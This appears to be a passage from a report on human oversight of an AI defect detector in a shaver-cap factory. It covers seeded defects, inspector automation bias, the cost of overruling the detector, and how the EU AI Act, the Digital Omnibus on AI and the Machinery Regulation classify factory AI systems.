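Seeding means adding parts with known defects to the stream. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested it with students who searched for rare letters on a screen and were shown where each seeded target had been. In one experiment with 32 people, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms stayed rare. This eases the worry that frequent defects make people see faults in good parts, though letters are less ambiguous than defects such as flow lines.

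But when people searched for two letters and the seeded trials contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. A plant that seeds only flow lines should therefore not expect inspectors to find more cracks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image.

Caruso and colleagues found that people leaned further towards answering "absent" when they received feedback after every image, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. It may be better to tell inspectors about the seeded defects they missed than to confirm each good cap.

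*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people over-rely on AI less when they judge before seeing its answer. This is difficult on the cap line because an inspector who receives only flagged caps already knows what the detector decided. The plant could mix the 288 flagged caps with the daily sample of 200 passed ones and hide which is which. The inspector would then judge 488 caps in about 24 minutes, and 18% of them would be defective, compared with 0.1% of the passed sample alone. Most of those defects would be types the detector already recognises, but adding a few caps from customer returns would give inspectors practice with types it misses. Staff would have to mark the added caps discreetly and remove them afterwards so that none reached a customer.

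Rotating inspectors between jobs makes sense because attention fades, and See and colleagues list job rotation among the factors that affect inspection. But it is hard to find a trial that measures how many more defects a factory catches this way. Rotation could also protect inspectors' skills if one of the jobs were inspecting a tray of caps without the detector.

See and colleagues note that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much, so each plant has to find the right pace through a trial on its own parts. Pereira and colleagues argue that telling operators how uncertain a system is does no good if they lack the authority to act on it. At the cap plant, stopping the line for ten minutes would delay about 100 caps, while a batch of resin that causes 50 extra escapes a day would cost 2,500 euros a day. Inspectors should therefore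 be able to stop the line on a reasonable suspicion, without a penalty if they are wrong. This recommendation is based on costs, because nobody seems to have measured how such authority changes what inspectors catch.

### The case for automating some checks

If an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, they can get the best results by always following its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, a person should then be involved. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that where AI is already better than people at a decision, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless the collaboration was deliberately designed.

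The cap plant can have this problem. An inspector who misses 20% of defects and is allowed to overrule the detector will release 18 of the 90 defective caps it caught. Escapes then rise from 10 to 28, and at the plant's costs this increase outweighs the good caps saved. The plant would do better to scrap every flagged cap, or to have inspectors review only flagged caps with scores in a suitable range.

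People detect defects even less reliably when defects are extremely rare. If one part in a million is defective and each part takes three seconds to inspect, an inspector will see a defect about once every 833 hours. See and colleagues consider human detection ineffective at such rates and recommend watching the process for changes that lead to defects.

There are good reasons to keep people as checkers in some settings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used AI to score sleep recordings. They usually did not beat the AI at marking individual events, but when they used it as a quality-control step, they often did better than the AI on overall counts that matter clinically. The paper also argues that people cope better with cases unlike the training data. At Siemens, workers who checked circuit boards with the help of heatmaps slightly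 outperformed the model. A model that beats inspectors today may also fall behind them when a supplier changes the resin, so even a fully automated check needs people to inspect a random sample of its decisions.

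## What European law and international standards require

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk, and an ordinary defect detector is not one of them. The Act does not require the cap plant to have two inspectors label each image or to sample the caps that the detector passed, so these steps remain a matter of good practice and customer demands. The rules are much stricter for AI that protects people from injury or manages workers.

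### Which factory systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. The listed laws cover machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, among other things.

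A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses that matter most in factories are deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified this definition in July 2026 and excluded systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. A flow line affects a shaver cap's appearance but does not make it dangerous, so the cap detector is not a safety component.

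An AI system with a harmless purpose can still count as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. It is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Failures include missed detections and drift, but purely financial loss does not count as danger. The draft is not binding. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

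Four factory systems come out as follows:

| System | High-risk? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cap defect detector | No | AI literacy only |
| Robot's person detection | Normally yes | Machinery Regulation |
| Fatigue monitor | Yes, if managers use it to monitor workers or assign tasks | AI Act |
| Maintenance predictor | Only if missed maintenance could injure people or damage property, and the product needs independent assessment | Depends on the product |

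**Person detection.** Stopping a robot when somebody comes too close is a safety function. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It does not define the term, so manufacturers can argue about whether a model that stays fixed after training counts. Manufacturers can assess other person-detection devices themselves if they follow official standards that cover all the requirements. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, which suggests that a device eligible for self-assessment can still be high-risk.

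A fatigue-monitoring wristband that warns only its wearer and keeps no record probably falls outside Annex III, but it is covered if supervisors use its readings to move inspectors to other jobs. The Act exempts some low-risk Annex III systems, but never those that profile people, and estimating a worker's fatigue from personal data very likely counts as profiling. The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban would cover a camera that detects anger but not one that detects drowsiness.

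Software that predicts when machine parts will wear out is a safety component if it covers a press brake that could crush a hand when worn, but not if it covers a conveyor bearing that would only stop the line. A bearing that could wreck the machine is a borderline case, because the draft guidelines count damage to property but not purely financial loss.

Inspection of safety-critical parts is harder to classify. A detector that looks for cracks in the welds of pressure vessels, for example, stays in the factory and never becomes part of the vessel, but a missed crack could kill somebody. The European Commission's draft describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, which would leave this detector out. But the Omnibus provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", without repeating that condition. A manufacturer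 of such vessels would be safer getting legal advice than relying on the exclusion for quality control.

### Who must do what

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. A plant that builds a system for its own use is both. Suppose the cap plant buys a fatigue monitor that falls under Annex III. The duties match the three jobs that people do for AI:

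| Job | The supplier, as provider | The plant, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and check data | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and look for bias and gaps (Article 10) | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26) |
| Notice a bad model | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions (Article 14) | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may pose a risk (Article 26) |
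| Interpret results | Enable overseers to interpret results, stay aware of automation bias and overrule or stop the system (Article 14) | Assign oversight to suitable people and support them (Article 26) |

Under Article 10, the supplier must also keep track of where its data came from, how people labelled them and what it assumes the data measure. For a fatigue monitor, the main assumption might be that a slower heart rate means a tired inspector. Recording this assumption lets others object that heart rate also slows when an inspector sits down.

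The supplier may need sensitive data to check for bias. For example, checking whether an optical heart-rate sensor works equally well on different skin colours could require data on ethnicity. The Omnibus allows this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The supplier must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Plants may also do such checks under the same safeguards, including on AI that is not high-risk, but the new provision does not require them to.

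Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The supplier can build measures into the product, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the plant to carry out. A supervisor who gets a fatigue warning must be able to disregard it. If the software automatically locks the inspector out of the workstation and nobody can reverse that, the design does not meet the requirement.

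Article 26, the most important part for a factory manager to read, requires the plant to follow the supplier's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". The plant must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the monitor. Another article gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. This partly meets the demand for explanations in the Commission's 2021 Industry 5.0 paper, but it does not cover systems outside the high-risk class.

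A plant can also take on a provider's duties by accident. If it uses a purchased defect detector to count each inspector's mistakes and bases bonuses on the counts, the detector is being used to evaluate workers. It therefore becomes a high-risk system, and the plant becomes its provider. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must share documentation and known failure modes with the plant, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. The risk of becoming a provider is another reason to keep inspection records out of performance reviews.

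### Machinery has its own rules

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a robot that uses AI to detect people would have had to meet both this regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, in legislation that has to apply by 2 August 2028.

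EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes this as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on data governance, human oversight, quality management, logs and incident reporting. Article 26 is not on that list, so as the text stands, the employer of somebody who oversees a robot's safety system would have no duty under the AI Act to give that person suitable training and authority. General EU law on workplace safety still requires training in the use of machines, but it was not written to address automation bias.

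The Machinery Regulation already contains several rules that matter for AI from January 2027:

- Neither operators nor the machine may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. Operators could not, for example, correct a robot's false alarms in a way that taught it to ignore people in dark overalls.
- For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
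- Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible. The principles they have to consider include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

The last rule also affects defect detection. An inspection cell in which a robot arm moves the camera is a machine, although software that scores photographs is not. The cell's manufacturer must consider how long an operator has to watch the screen, even though the detector is not high-risk. A plant that builds such a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

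### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty (weaker since July 2026) and the ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including monitoring workers (originally 2 August 2026) |
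| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components and products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027), and the latest date for the new AI rules for machinery |

The literacy duty also covers ordinary AI, so the cap plant already has to comply with it. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, and they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators wanted to spare small companies a stricter duty. The cap plant could sensibly comply by running a short course on false alarms, escapes and the detector's known weaknesses.

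Older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a supplier sells the first unit of a fatigue monitor in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product after 2 December without meeting the new requirements. A plant that buys one in 2029 would have no duties under Article 26 either, provided the design has not changed significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as such a change. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though the product may need correcting.

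Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus mostly delayed excessive demands on high-risk systems rather than removing them. This criticism applies less to factory inspection, because most defect detectors were never likely to be high-risk and the Omnibus has made their exclusion clearer.

### What technical standards add

The Act requires representative data and effective oversight but does not explain how to measure either. Technical standards are meant to fill in this detail, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An international standard from ISO and IEC has this effect only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the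 EU lists it.

For data, the main international work is the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. ISO and IEC had published five parts by early 2025:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Terms and overview |
| 2 | Measures of data quality |
| 3 | Requirements for managing data quality |
| 4 | A process for achieving it, including labelling |
| 5 | Governance, meaning how an organisation's leaders direct and oversee the work |

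A plant can use the series to decide what to measure and who is responsible, but it has to set its own limits. It also has to choose measures that reveal the problem, since the overall error rate can be low even when half of the "defective" labels are wrong.

Work on human oversight is less advanced. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting their guidance, ISO/IEC 42105. They had already published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on how people or other systems can take control of an automated AI system. It helps with designing a stop button or a handover, but not with checking whether an inspector recognises when to use them.

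CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are preparing the standards that support the AI Act. These include one on the quality and governance of datasets and another on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission originally expected the standards in spring 2025, and the Omnibus cites their delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation either. Until such standards exist, machinery manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards once the EU has listed them.

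### Does the law assume better overseers than factories have?

The main criticism of the oversight rules is that they depend on people catching errors, which people often do badly, especially when a system rarely fails. Article 14 requires the supplier to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but somebody can know about the bias and still accept a wrong result. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or explicitly requires anybody to measure the share they do catch. A plant could therefore appoint and train a supervisor without finding out whether that person stops bad decisions.

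Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to provide capable overseers. If a supervisor has ten seconds to judge each fatigue warning, or gets into trouble for overruling the software, the plant has not given that person the necessary support and authority. Providers of high-risk systems must separately manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, so human oversight is not the only safeguard against a bad model.

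This defence is convincing on the supervisor's authority, which an inspector can check by reading the plant's procedures and talking to staff. It is weaker on competence, since a certificate shows only that somebody attended a course. The plant could produce better evidence by mixing 20 deliberately wrong warnings into a training session and counting how many the supervisor overrules. Standards could make it routine to test supervisors this way. The Machinery Regulation's rule on lengthy concentration is a more realistic response to the same weakness, because it requires the manufacturer to consider changing the job instead of relying on the operator to stay alert.
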